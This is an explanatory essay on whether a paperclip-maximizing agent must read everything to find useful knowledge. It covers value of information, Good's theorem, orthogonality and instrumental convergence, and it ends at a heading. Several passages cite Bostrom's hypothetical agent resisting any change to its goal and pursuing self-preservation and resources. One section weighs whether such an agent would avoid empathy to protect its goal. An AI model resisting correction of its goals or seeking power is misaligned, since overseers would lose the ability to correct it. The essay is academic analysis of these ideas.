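# Must a goal-directed agent examine everything to find the knowledge it can use?

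## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist has access to a library. Some of the books would help it, probably including a manual on wire drawing but not a history of hymn tunes. However, the agent has read neither, and the history might have a chapter on organ pipes that suggests a faster way to bend steel. If the agent cannot be sure how useful a book is until it has read it, must it read every book to find the ones it can use?

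According to the exhaustive search argument, an agent that can't tell in advance which knowledge will help must examine all of it. The argument came up in a 2013 forum exchange about such an agent, but it applies well beyond libraries. If it is sound, an agent with a goal has to look into everything it can, including knowledge that could damage it or change what it wants. Whether it is sound depends on a few ideas from decision theory (the study of how to choose well under uncertainty) and on which meaning of "must" is intended.

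### An agent with one goal

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal. For the agent in the library, paperclips are the final goal. Steel, electricity and a reader's ticket are instrumental goals, and so is knowledge. The agent has no curiosity, so an unread book matters to it only if reading the book would have led to more paperclips.

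Writers on artificial intelligence call this imagined agent a paperclip maximizer. Nick Bostrom described an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It is a machine far more capable than any human, its sole goal is to manufacture paperclips, and it resists any attempt to change that goal. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the idea first, on a mailing list. Paperclips make a good example because nobody has strong feelings about them.

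The library example also gives the agent a fixed goal, which stays the same whatever the agent learns. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a short argument for expecting this. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. Turning itself into an agent that wants something else would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it will not deliberately make that change. The argument does not rule out a change that the agent did not foresee. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) doubt even the deliberate case, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. It seems safest to treat the fixed goal as a stipulation, which keeps the first question simple and can be dropped later to see what happens.

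### What a piece of information is worth

An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to needs a way to compare those actions. The standard way is expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products for each action. For a paperclip maximizer, the utility can be the number of paperclips. Suppose one machine makes 1,000 clips for certain, and another has a one in ten chance of making 20,000 and otherwise makes none. The second machine's expected output is 2,000 clips, so the agent chooses it, even though it will probably get none.

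Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so assuming it doesn't show what an agent ultimately wants. It is still a substantive assumption about what it means to pursue those wants well, and Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that any sufficiently optimized agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

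In the same framework, the value of information is the expected result of choosing with the information minus the expected result of choosing without it. Information that would not change the agent's choice therefore has no value, as Stanford's teaching notes *Value-of-Information* state.

In a comment on Vaniver's post *Value of Information: Four Examples*, a reader whose partner worked in a hospital described a rule used there: "don't test if it won't change the treatment". An elderly woman had classic symptoms of cancer, and a simple test would have shown whether she had it. The staff did not run the test because she needed treatment for something else first, and a positive result would not have changed what they did next.

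The hospital staff did not know what the test would show, but they knew the result would be of no use for the decision they had to make. An agent can estimate what a piece of information is worth without knowing its content. Screening in advance means deciding whether to acquire information before knowing its content, and the staff did this without any special foresight.

The estimate can also be a matter of degree. Another commenter under the same post worked out how much it is worth to learn the exact difference between two options when one's uncertainty about that difference follows a bell curve. Consider an agent choosing between two wire-bending machines, where the curve's standard deviation (the usual measure of its spread) is 1,000 clips. If the agent has no idea which machine is better, learning the difference is worth about 400 clips. If it already expects one machine to be better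 by 1,000 clips, learning the difference is worth about 83, because the answer will probably confirm the choice it was going to make anyway. The agent can calculate both figures before it learns anything about how the machines really compare.

In the library, the agent can judge a book by its title, its subject, the other books that cite it, and how useful the last ten books from the same shelf were. Any of these may mislead it. The history of hymn tunes may really contain the trick with the steel, in which case an agent that skipped it has lost paperclips. But it lost them by making a reasonable bet that went wrong, as it might with the 20,000-clip machine. Although the agent cannot know what an unread book contains, it does not follow that the agent cannot judge whether to read it.

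The exhaustive search argument is stronger when it comes to where the agent gets its estimates. Vaniver found that the method was poorly suited to choosing a career, where listing the options is probably harder than picking from them. Before doing any research, one cannot predict well what it will turn up, and it is hard to put a number on its value. Decision theorists speak of a "small world" when the agent can list every relevant possibility beforehand, as it could in principle in chess. The calculations above assume a small world. An agent that has never seen a book, or doesn't know what books are for, is in a much worse position than the hospital staff.

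### Two theses about goals and means

The paperclip example rests on two claims about intelligent agents. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom, 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and nothing in that skill stops an agent from using all of it to make paperclips.

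Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips could still be a good scientist. Anyone who objects that it would study paperclips and ignore electromagnetism is, he says, claiming to know a better policy for producing paperclips than the agent does. A sufficiently capable agent would see the use of electromagnetism as well as its critic can, and could act on that without loving science. It would need an estimate, at least as good as ours, of how many more paperclips a line of research would bring. His reply therefore assumes that the agent can screen research in advance, at least for whole fields of inquiry.

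*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. On this view, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair point about the minds we know, but it is weaker as an objection to the thesis, which concerns which agents are possible rather than which ones evolution or engineers are likely to produce. It also doesn't support the exhaustive search argument, because an organism whose needs steer its learning leaves most things unexamined.

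The other claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means whatever their final goals, because those means are useful for many different goals. Bostrom's 2012 list of such means includes self-preservation, cognitive enhancement and acquiring resources. He adds that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" for similar reasons.

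Tarsney gives a more exact argument for this. An agent can always ignore free information and do what it would have done anyway, so the information never removes an option and may add some. He grants that information is almost never entirely free. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the thesis less support. He asked which choices instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are random, and found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, also reports a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list.

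Even if knowledge is useful for most goals, an agent will not necessarily seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines: that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and that agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A paperclip maximizer has no such scruples, but it may still not seek useful knowledge, because it could spend the time making paperclips instead.

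Bostrom concedes much the same point. If knowledge takes time, effort or storage, an agent might prefer to have less of it, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. With a good guide to what is useful, a paperclip maximizer could leave most information unexamined. Bostrom's extreme example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

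### Three meanings of "must"

"It must read every book" can mean at least three different things, and people who disagree about the exhaustive search argument may have different meanings in mind.

In one sense, "must" means that reading everything is the best policy in expectation. Suppose 1,000 books remain unread, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a trick that would yield 50,000 extra clips. Reading a book then gains the agent 5 clips in expectation. If the agent could make 10 clips in the time it takes to read a book, it should go back to making clips. If it could make only 2, it should read all 1,000 books. In this sense, whether the agent must read everything depends on these numbers, and having a goal isn't enough to settle it.

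Reading everything is, almost by definition, the only way to guarantee that the agent misses nothing useful, since any unread book might have contained something it could use. In the example, if the agent stops reading, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one of the 1,000 books held the trick. But the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and guaranteeing that it misses nothing would mean giving up 10,000 of them for an expected return of 5,000. The agent would have to search fully only if ruling out a miss were worth giving up any number of paperclips, and the goal of making paperclips doesn't imply that.

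When searching uses no resources that an agent needs for anything else, maximizing expected utility can lead it to search as thoroughly as it would if it wanted a guarantee. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the gain never quite reaches zero, so an agent with no better use for its resources keeps checking. Such an agent could well read the whole library for the same reason.

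The remaining meaning is that an agent must examine everything to become as good at making paperclips as any agent could be. A suitable comparison is an agent that knew everything relevant about its surroundings from the start. The agent that sensibly left the library may always fall short of this standard, because the trick was in one of the last 1,000 books and it will never find out. The greatest possible competence can therefore require more searching than the best expected result does. It need not require reading every book, because the agent might also find the trick at the workbench or hear it from an engineer, and a book with no bearing on paperclips wouldn't improve its skill at making them. But the agent may be unable to tell which books are irrelevant without opening them.

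Bostrom says that an agent would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind if its goals were fairly unbounded and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to shape the future as it likes. Even then, the agent could weigh that value against what it would have to give up to improve.

How much these three requirements differ depends on the situation, which the eight cases vary in four ways. The first is what the agent gives up to look, which may be nothing, a fee for each inspection, or the thinking time of a robot that has to act soon. The second is the structure of what the agent searches. A book may point to other books, for example, while a box may reveal only its own contents. The third is what the agent can conceive of, since it cannot estimate the worth of a discovery for which it has no concept. The fourth is the effect of looking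 on the agent itself, which may be damaged beyond repair or end up with a different goal from the one it started with.

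## The paperclip maximizer that cannot know which knowledge will help

The exhaustive search argument comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Decision Theory FAQ*, which crazy88 co-wrote and last updated in March 2013. In one of the FAQ's examples, a diner called Jane must choose between a hamburger and monkfish without knowing whether the chef is any good. The philosopher David Pearce recalls on his website, HedWeb, that the use of Jane as a model of rationality provoked him. He thinks choosing the burger is irrational because Jane gives too little weight to what the cow would have preferred.

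The commenters moved on from Jane to the paperclip maximizer, and to whether an agent could be perfectly rational while caring nothing about suffering. One of them asked what an agent would gain by feeling other people's suffering. Even if its goal were to reduce suffering, it could measure the suffering and work out on paper how to bring the figure down. Another commenter, whowhowho, thought this was the wrong question, because a paperclip maximizer can't limit itself to useful knowledge if it doesn't know beforehand which knowledge that is. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

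1. A paperclip maximizer wants to be as good as possible at making paperclips.
2. It has no oracle, so it cannot know whether a piece of knowledge will be useful until it has it.
3. The only way for it to become as good as possible is therefore to examine everything and keep what is useful.
4. In time it will have to examine suffering, including what suffering feels like, because it cannot prove in advance that this knowledge is useless.
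5. It probably cannot understand suffering without empathy.
6. An agent that understands suffering through empathy may come to care about it and lose interest in paperclips.

The exhaustive search argument is complete at step 3, and the later steps apply it to suffering. whowhowho was less sure of those, and left open whether one can understand that pain hurts without understanding that hurting is bad, and whether an agent that had become empathic could go back.

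### From "it might help" to "the agent must look"

The opening premise is only roughly true, because the greatest possible skill and the most paperclips can come apart.

In the comments under his page on the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky was willing to call the thesis true if a paperclip maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100% as systems became more sophisticated. The exhaustive search argument starts from something like Christiano's standard, but a paperclip maximizer has no reason to meet that standard if gaining the last few per cent would use more resources than it would bring in.

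It is hard to dispute that the agent has no oracle, but less clear what follows from that. crazy88's guide distinguishes right decisions from rational ones. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision was right, since it turned out at least as well as any alternative would have. But it wasn't rational, because he had no good reason to expect to win. Conversely, a paperclip maximizer without an oracle can choose its books rationally and still open some of the wrong ones.

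whowhowho goes from the claim that the agent cannot read only the useful books to the claim that it must read all of them. There are many policies in between. The agent could start with the engineering manuals, try one book from every other shelf, and give up on a shelf after ten useless books in a row. It would waste some time and miss some good books, but it would not need an oracle.

The argument has the same problem when it turns to suffering. An agent that maximizes expected utility goes by probabilities, so it doesn't have to examine suffering just because it can't prove that the knowledge will be useless. The knowledge may still be very unlikely to help. The agent also can't prove that examining suffering will be harmless, or that an hour spent bending wire wouldn't be more useful. If a lack of proof were enough to create a duty, the agent would have a duty both to examine suffering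 and to leave it alone.

The commenter whowhowho suggested that a superintelligence does not have to guess, because its thinking has no limits, but elsewhere described every attempt by the paperclip maximizer to learn something as a shot in the dark. Both claims can be true in a sense, because even an agent with unlimited thinking power would not know what is in a book it has never opened. But it would draw every possible inference from the title, the author and the neighbouring books, so its estimates would be much better than ours. Greater intelligence therefore makes it easier to judge in advance which books are worth reading, which weakens the case for reading everything.

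Examining everything wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The agent would still have to recognise what is useful after reading it. Some knowledge, like that of radio waves, becomes useful only later, in combination with other things. With 1,000 books there are 499,500 pairs to consider, and far more combinations of three. An agent that didn't know which combinations were promising would still be stuck after reading the whole library.

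### What it takes to understand suffering

The agent has an ordinary reason to study suffering even without the exhaustive search argument. Humans may work in its factories, sell it steel or try to switch it off, and they do many things to avoid pain. The remaining dispute is about what kind of understanding it needs.

One commenter replied to whowhowho that a predictive model of human behaviour is enough. If some creatures sort pebbles into heaps and regard a heap of 91 as incorrect, an agent dealing with them only needs to know that they scatter such heaps, and doesn't have to agree that the heaps are incorrect. Similarly, a student can learn that a professor approves of a claim about literature without learning whether it is true. In the case of suffering, the agent could learn that humans try to stop certain experiences. With enough knowledge of this kind, it could predict people well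 without having felt anything itself.

whowhowho answered that knowing why people avoid something gives more predictive power, because it handles counterfactual cases better. This is a good point against a model that only records regularities. Suppose that workers leave a wire mill whenever the temperature passes 40 degrees. From the record alone, the agent can't tell what they would do if it gave them cooling vests. If it knows that they leave because the heat hurts them, it can predict that they would stay.

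But "because the heat hurts them" is a fact about causes, and an agent can know it without sharing the pain. An anaesthetist can predict what a drug will do to a patient's pain without being in pain. To support the empathy premise, one would need a case where two agents know all the same causes but only the one that feels the pain predicts correctly, and such a case is hard to think of.

The premise is more plausible as a claim about effort. People often predict how others will react by imagining themselves in the same situation. This takes a few seconds, whereas building a causal model of someone's nervous system would take enormous work. An agent that felt pain roughly as humans do could use the same shortcut. But a very different agent's reactions might be a poor guide to ours, and it might do better to use a rough model of human behaviour than to acquire the capacity to suffer.

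whowhowho also rejected the idea that understanding something is just a matter of modelling and predicting it. To understand suffering empathically, on this view, is to suffer along with the person who is suffering. As suffering is itself bad, an empathic agent would not cause it, all else being equal. Someone replied that this was really a disagreement about the word "understanding".

That seems right, and the argument uses "understanding" in both senses. If understanding means prediction, the agent has good reason to understand suffering, but the argument doesn't explain why this would change its goal. Suffering along with others could more plausibly change its goal, but then it is unclear why the best possible paperclip maximizer would need that kind of understanding. All else is also not equal for the maximizer, because sparing people may mean making fewer paperclips.

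Another suggestion in the discussion, which does not depend on the meaning of a word, was that a sufficiently detailed model of a suffering person might suffer too. An agent that predicted people very thoroughly might then end up with suffering inside it. But the suffering would not affect what the agent did unless the model were connected to whatever chooses its actions. A simpler model might make the same predictions without reproducing everything that goes on in the person.

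To support the last step, whowhowho gave the example of someone who studies theology to defend Christianity better and ends up convinced that there are no good arguments for it. This does happen to people, but such a person presumably defended Christianity because they thought it was true. Defending it was an instrumental goal, which they gave up when they stopped believing. A paperclip maximizer does not make paperclips because of a belief that could turn out to be false.

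Bostrom also argues that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and act on, an agent could be excellent at working out means to its ends and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. It is a separate question whether learning could change a final goal in some other way, as in the commenters' example of Gandhi and a corrupting book.

### Knowledge that is not worth having

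In his 2012 paper, Bostrom denies that every kind of knowledge or rationality helps with every goal. He considers an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could offer this agent a series of bets that each look favourable to it but together guarantee it a loss. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, has little to lose from a few inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of sorting them out.

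Useful knowledge may also take more resources than it is worth. For a new technology, Bostrom includes the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it, and fit it in with everything else. His sea squirt can do without part of its brain because it has few decisions left to make. A paperclip maximizer with a planet to convert has many decisions ahead of it, so the sea squirt is a fairly weak comparison. The example shows that knowledge can stop being worth maintaining, but not that this will happen soon to an ambitious agent.

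Ignorance is sometimes an advantage in itself. An agent might have a final goal that involves not knowing certain facts. It might also gain from ignorance when dealing with others, for example when it wants to make a commitment they will trust. According to Bostrom, the standard result that information never has negative value depends on assumptions that often fail, such as the assumption that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind.

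A defender of exhaustive search can reply that Bostrom assumes the agent can judge which information is useful. He says information is worthless to an agent that *knows* it will never affect any of its decisions, and the defender denies that a paperclip maximizer could ever know this. That is reasonable for most of the library, but the agent can sensibly leave a book unread without being certain that it is worthless.

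### Judging research as well as anyone can

Yudkowsky's reply about electromagnetism assumes that the agent can judge research at least as well as we can. He also imagines aliens offering us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out which policies led to the most paperclips, and we would keep growing food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. He accepts that it would have to decide which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing power on. It could rank them by the expected number of paperclips.

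Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to critics who think a curious agent would beat a paperclip maximizer at science, but it doesn't answer someone who says that nobody can judge which research will be useful. If nobody can, the agent could judge as well as we do and still have no idea what to read. The reply is even compatible with exhaustive search, since an agent with no curiosity would read everything if that were the best way to get paperclips.

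People can judge in advance, with some success, which knowledge will help them. Engineers who want stronger wire read about metallurgy before they read about hymn tunes. If nobody could make such judgements, the engineers would do just as well starting with the hymns, which is very hard to believe. Their judgement is sometimes badly wrong, but it is still good enough to decide where to look first.

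### If nobody can judge

Perhaps there are some kinds of knowledge for which the extreme claim is true, and an agent cannot put any probability on finding something useful. In crazy88's guide this is a "decision under ignorance", where one knows the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. The guide describes several rules for such decisions. Suppose that reading a book costs the agent 10 clips, and that the book contains either nothing useful or a trick worth 50,000. The rules then give different advice:

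| Rule | How it works | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Choose the option with the best worst outcome | Don't read, since the agent might lose 10 clips |
| Maximax | Choose the option with the best possible outcome | Read, since the agent might gain 49,990 |
| Optimism-pessimism | Weigh the best and worst outcomes by how optimistic the agent is | Read, if its optimism is above 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
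| Insufficient reason | Treat the outcomes as equally likely | Read, since the expected gain is 24,990 |

None of these rules gives much support to exhaustive search. Under maximin, the agent would read nothing, which seems far too cautious when it could gain so much for 10 clips. The problem with treating the outcomes as equally likely is that the answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. The guide's example is a traveller who knows nothing about the weather at their destination. The chance of rain is one half if they distinguish rain from no rain, but two thirds if they distinguish heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain. Likewise, the agent could make a book look more promising just by listing more ways it might be useful.

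Philosophers sometimes represent deep uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies this approach to altruists, whose actions may have very important indirect effects that are hard to foresee. Mogensen combines it with the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range.

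Suppose the chance that the library book contains the trick is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The expected gain from reading it is then between half a clip and 50 clips, and reading it means giving up 10. Neither choice is better across the whole range, so the rule permits the agent either to read the book or to leave it alone, which makes it hard to conclude that the agent *must* read it.

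Uncertainty may seldom be this bad. The forum post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that if we could never justify choosing one action over another, we could not justify even basic learning, which seems to conflict with instrumental convergence. This also counts against whowhowho, because anyone confident that basic learning is worthwhile is judging what some knowledge is worth before having it.

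### What rationality alone favours

Rationality might still push every agent towards more knowledge, whatever the agent wants. In his study of agents with random desires, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are random and independent, so no outcome has an advantage at the start. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions.

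Sia's bias towards leaving less to chance appears when she has three or more actions to choose from. Suppose one action leads to a certain outcome and another could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. The value of the uncertain action is the average of four random numbers, which will usually be middling. The value of the certain action is a single random number, which is more often very high or very low. Sia chooses the action with the highest value, so she chooses the certain action more often. For his proof, Gallow assumes that the random numbers follow the same bell curve. He measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The certain action scores 1 and the uncertain one 0.5.

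If Sia greatly improved her own thinking, she would leave more to chance, because she can't tell now what she would choose afterwards. Gallow takes this as some reason to think she is less likely to seek cognitive enhancement. The same could be true of reading a book that might lead her in any of a hundred directions.

Her bias towards choices that allow more choices later, by contrast, can favour gaining knowledge. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take the prize on offer that day or wait for the next day's prize, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes, there is only a one in five chance that the first is the one she wants most, so she will probably wait. She would have a similar reason to read a book that opened up new options. The two tendencies may well conflict, and the results don't show that the one favouring knowledge is generally stronger.

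Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind first would be a mistake, because that would delay the milk.

He even describes a case where an agent that wants nothing but paperclips gives up some of them to avoid learning something. The agent first decides whether to hand over 90 clips, and then whether to hand over one more. The day before, someone who had studied its program predicted the second decision, and gave it 100 clips if they expected it to hand over the single clip. These predictions are never wrong. If the agent keeps the 90 clips, it learns what the prediction was.

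Gallow supposes that the agent chooses whatever it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Once it knows the prediction, it already knows whether it has the 100 clips, so handing over a clip would only be a loss and it will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If the agent instead pays the 90 clips to avoid learning the prediction, handing over one more is a sign that it has the 100, so it hands over the clip and finishes with 9. An agent that could commit itself to a plan would keep the 90, learn the prediction, hand over the single clip anyway and finish with 99.

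The case is artificial, but it bears on the exhaustive search argument. According to that argument, a paperclip maximizer would contradict its own goal if it deliberately avoided learning. The agent in this example avoids learning because it expects more paperclips that way.

The other results apply less to paperclip maximizers than they might seem to. We can't infer how much Sia likes one outcome from how much she likes another, whereas a paperclip maximizer is indifferent between any two outcomes with the same number of paperclips. Gallow's paper doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer would avoid knowledge, but it does undermine the idea that rationality alone makes an agent want all the knowledge it can get. A case for exhaustive search would therefore have to rely on the agent's particular goal and circumstances.

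### A patient agent with a great deal at stake

Some circumstances favour very extensive searching. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a long future and enough material for a trillion trillion paperclips, and a line of research has one chance in a billion of increasing the total by one part in a million. The expected gain is a billion paperclips, so the agent should go ahead if the research uses electricity that would otherwise have made a thousand. The history of hymn tunes might well pass the same test, as might almost any other subject that takes few resources to study.

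Bostrom gives some reasons to take such an agent seriously. With mature technology, acquiring more resources would take less and less effort. The agent could use the surplus to build computers to find better ways of using what it had, and this could go on indefinitely even if each improvement was much smaller than the last. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't necessarily stop it, because it would give less weight to the effort of later expansion as well as to the benefits.

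But an agent with this much at stake also loses a lot from delay. If it makes its trillion trillion paperclips at a steady rate over a million years, stopping production for an hour loses it more than 100 trillion paperclips, so the research worth a billion would not justify the stop. For the argument to work, the agent has to be able to investigate while its factories keep running. Even then, an improvement found early will apply to more paperclips than one found late. The agent should therefore look first where it expects to find the most, so it still needs to estimate what different inquiries are worth.

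High stakes also make it harder to justify learning anything that might end the agent's interest in paperclips, because nearly all of the trillion trillion paperclips would then be at risk. To gain a billion in expectation, the agent should accept that risk only if its probability is below about one in a million billion. It could reasonably read about hymn tunes and build detailed models of human behaviour, and still refuse to acquire empathy. whowhowho would object that the agent cannot tell in advance which knowledge is dangerous. But if it could not tell, it would have to suspect the hymn tunes as well, and would no longer have a good reason to read about them.

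## A free experiment before a choice

So far, reading a book has taken time that the agent could have spent making paperclips. Now suppose that looking takes no time or other resources, and that the agent has only one choice to make.

The agent can make its next batch of clips by either of two processes. Process A is certain to make 100 clips. Process B is new, and makes 300 clips if it works and none if it fails. The agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that B works, so B's expected output is 60 clips. Without more information, the agent should choose A.

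If the agent could find out for certain whether B works, it would run B when B works and A when it doesn't. Before finding out, it would expect 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 clips. Perfect information, which means knowing for certain which of the possibilities the agent considers is true, is therefore worth 40 clips here.

Usually the agent can only run an imperfect test. Suppose 1,000 agents run a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not B works. B works for 200 of them, and 180 of those get a positive result. B fails for the other 800, but 80 of those also get a positive result. So after a positive result, the chance that B works is 180 in 260, or about 69 per cent, and the agent should run B. After a negative result, the chance is below 3 per cent, and the agent should run A. The 260 agents that run B make 54,000 clips in total, and the 740 that run A make 74,000. That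 is an average of 128 clips per agent, 28 more than without the test.

A less accurate test may be worth nothing. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time, a positive result would raise B's expected output to about 82 clips, and the agent would run A whatever the result. Even learning a relevant fact with certainty can be worth nothing. Suppose the agent could learn which of two equally likely grades of steel it has, and B works three times in ten with one grade and once in ten with the other. B's expected output would be 90 clips with the first grade and 30 with the second, so A would still be better in both cases.

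### Why looking first is never worse on average

The information never had negative value in these cases, and the same is true much more widely. When information is free and certain other conditions hold, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by learning before it chooses. It expects to do better if the information might change its choice. Philosophers usually call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good.

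The table gives the expected number of clips from each process after each result of the 90 per cent test.

| | Positive result (probability 0.26) | Negative result (probability 0.74) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Process B | 208 | 8 | 60 |
| The better process for each result | 208 | 100 | 128 |

An agent that chooses without the test has to pick a whole row, and the best it can do is 100. If it runs the test first, it can pick the higher figure in each column. Whatever the result, that figure is at least as high as the one in the row it would otherwise have picked, so the average must be at least as high. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) say that the average of the maximums can't be lower than the maximum average.

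Let P(e) be the probability of result e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of option a once the agent has learned e. Σₑ is the sum over all the results, and maxₐ is the highest value among the options.

Choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Looking first: Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

The value of the information is the second quantity minus the first. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants the highest total income. It can impose one tax scheme on the whole country or give each state the scheme that maximizes that state's income, and the second policy can't produce a lower total.

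The theorem is about averages, so an individual agent can still lose by looking. Of the 1,000 agents above, 80 get a positive result although B fails, and each makes no clips instead of 100. Together they lose 8,000 clips, while the 180 agents that switch to a process that works gain 36,000. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that the theorem is less obvious than it looks, because even true evidence can mislead and it takes a proof to show that the misleading cases don't outweigh the others.

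The problem behind Good's theorem is older than the theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to C. D. Broad in 1914 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921, who both asked why we should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave the example of a card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. Then someone notices a mark on its back, and only 1 in 5 of the marked cards is a court card. Each figure is correct given its evidence, so it isn't clear why the second should be the better guide.

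The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had an answer in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms found in 1986 and describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Hosiasson published hers in 1931, showing that over a series of bets, a bettor with more information has a total expected gain at least as large as a bettor with less. David Blackwell extended the result in 1951, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954. Good published his three-page note in 1967 in reply to A. J. Ayer, who had raised the problem again using a bet on a horse. Good added that consulting evidence one already has is itself an observation, so the same argument applies to an agent looking through its own records.

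### Pricing the test before running it

The agent calculated that the test was worth 28 clips before knowing its result, using the chance that B works, the test's reliability and the output of each process. The exhaustive search argument starts from the claim that an agent can't know whether a piece of knowledge is useful until it has that knowledge. This is true here in one sense, since there is a 74 per cent chance that the test won't change the agent's choice. But the agent can still compare this test with another worth 15 clips, or with anything else it might do.

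The example also limits how much inquiry can be worth. According to Pettigrew, Hosiasson proved something more general than the theorem: if an agent can learn from one source of evidence everything it could learn from another, and both take the same resources to use, the first is worth at least as much as the second. The most the agent can learn about the choice between A and B is whether B works. So by the agent's own beliefs, all inquiry into this choice is worth at most 40 clips in total, even if the library holds 1,000 books on process B and the agent reads them all.

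The ceiling changes as the agent learns. After a negative test result, perfect information would be worth only about 5 more clips, because the agent is already fairly sure that B fails. After a positive result, it would be worth about 31, because there is still a substantial chance that running B is a mistake. Weighted by the probability of each result, these values average 12 clips, which equals the original 40 minus the test's value of 28.

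The ceiling of 40 clips is for one batch. If the agent were choosing a process for a million identical batches, the ceiling would be 40 million. A book about B might also help with some other decision that the agent hasn't reached yet, but the agent can still estimate the book's value. Pettigrew shows that the agent can assign probabilities to the decisions it might face, and the theorem still holds as long as the agent also takes into account what it learns from facing one decision rather than another. The ceiling doesn't account for processes the agent can't yet conceive of, such as a process C that one of the books might describe.

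When looking is free, the theorem gives exhaustive search its best support so far. An agent that could freely absorb the whole library would not need to screen the books, since it would never expect to lose by absorbing them all. Even then, it would only need the books that might change what it does. Ahmed and Salow also stress that looking is free only if it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity, and that Good never advised anyone to observe everything before acting.

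### What the proof needs

Several conditions have to hold for the proof to work:

1. The agent maximizes expected utility, gives each possibility a single probability, and keeps the same utilities when it learns.
2. The information is free. Afterwards the agent has the same options as before, with the same payoffs in the same circumstances.
3. Neither looking nor choosing affects the facts on which the payoffs depend, or gives evidence about them beyond the result itself.
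4. Exactly one of the possible results is true, and the agent learns exactly that one.
5. The agent is certain that it will respond correctly. Its new probability for any claim will be the one it previously gave that claim on the supposition of the result, and it will then choose the best option.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory and adds a technical condition about how probabilities add up over infinitely many possibilities. The condition makes no difference when the number of possibilities is finite, as it is in all the examples here.

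Some of these conditions are easy to break. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked one last time whether it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. His test was accurate but useless, because it used up the match. A paperclip maximizer would make the same mistake if it tested process B on its last coil of wire.

Observing something that has already happened avoids this danger. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, considers a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Before a bet on the next toss, someone offers to reveal the result of the previous one. A tail would prove that the coin is fair, and a head would raise the chance that it has two heads to two thirds. Learning the result doesn't change the coin. As his title suggests, going from such observations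 to experiments, where the agent makes something happen, takes a further step.

### Information that only looks free

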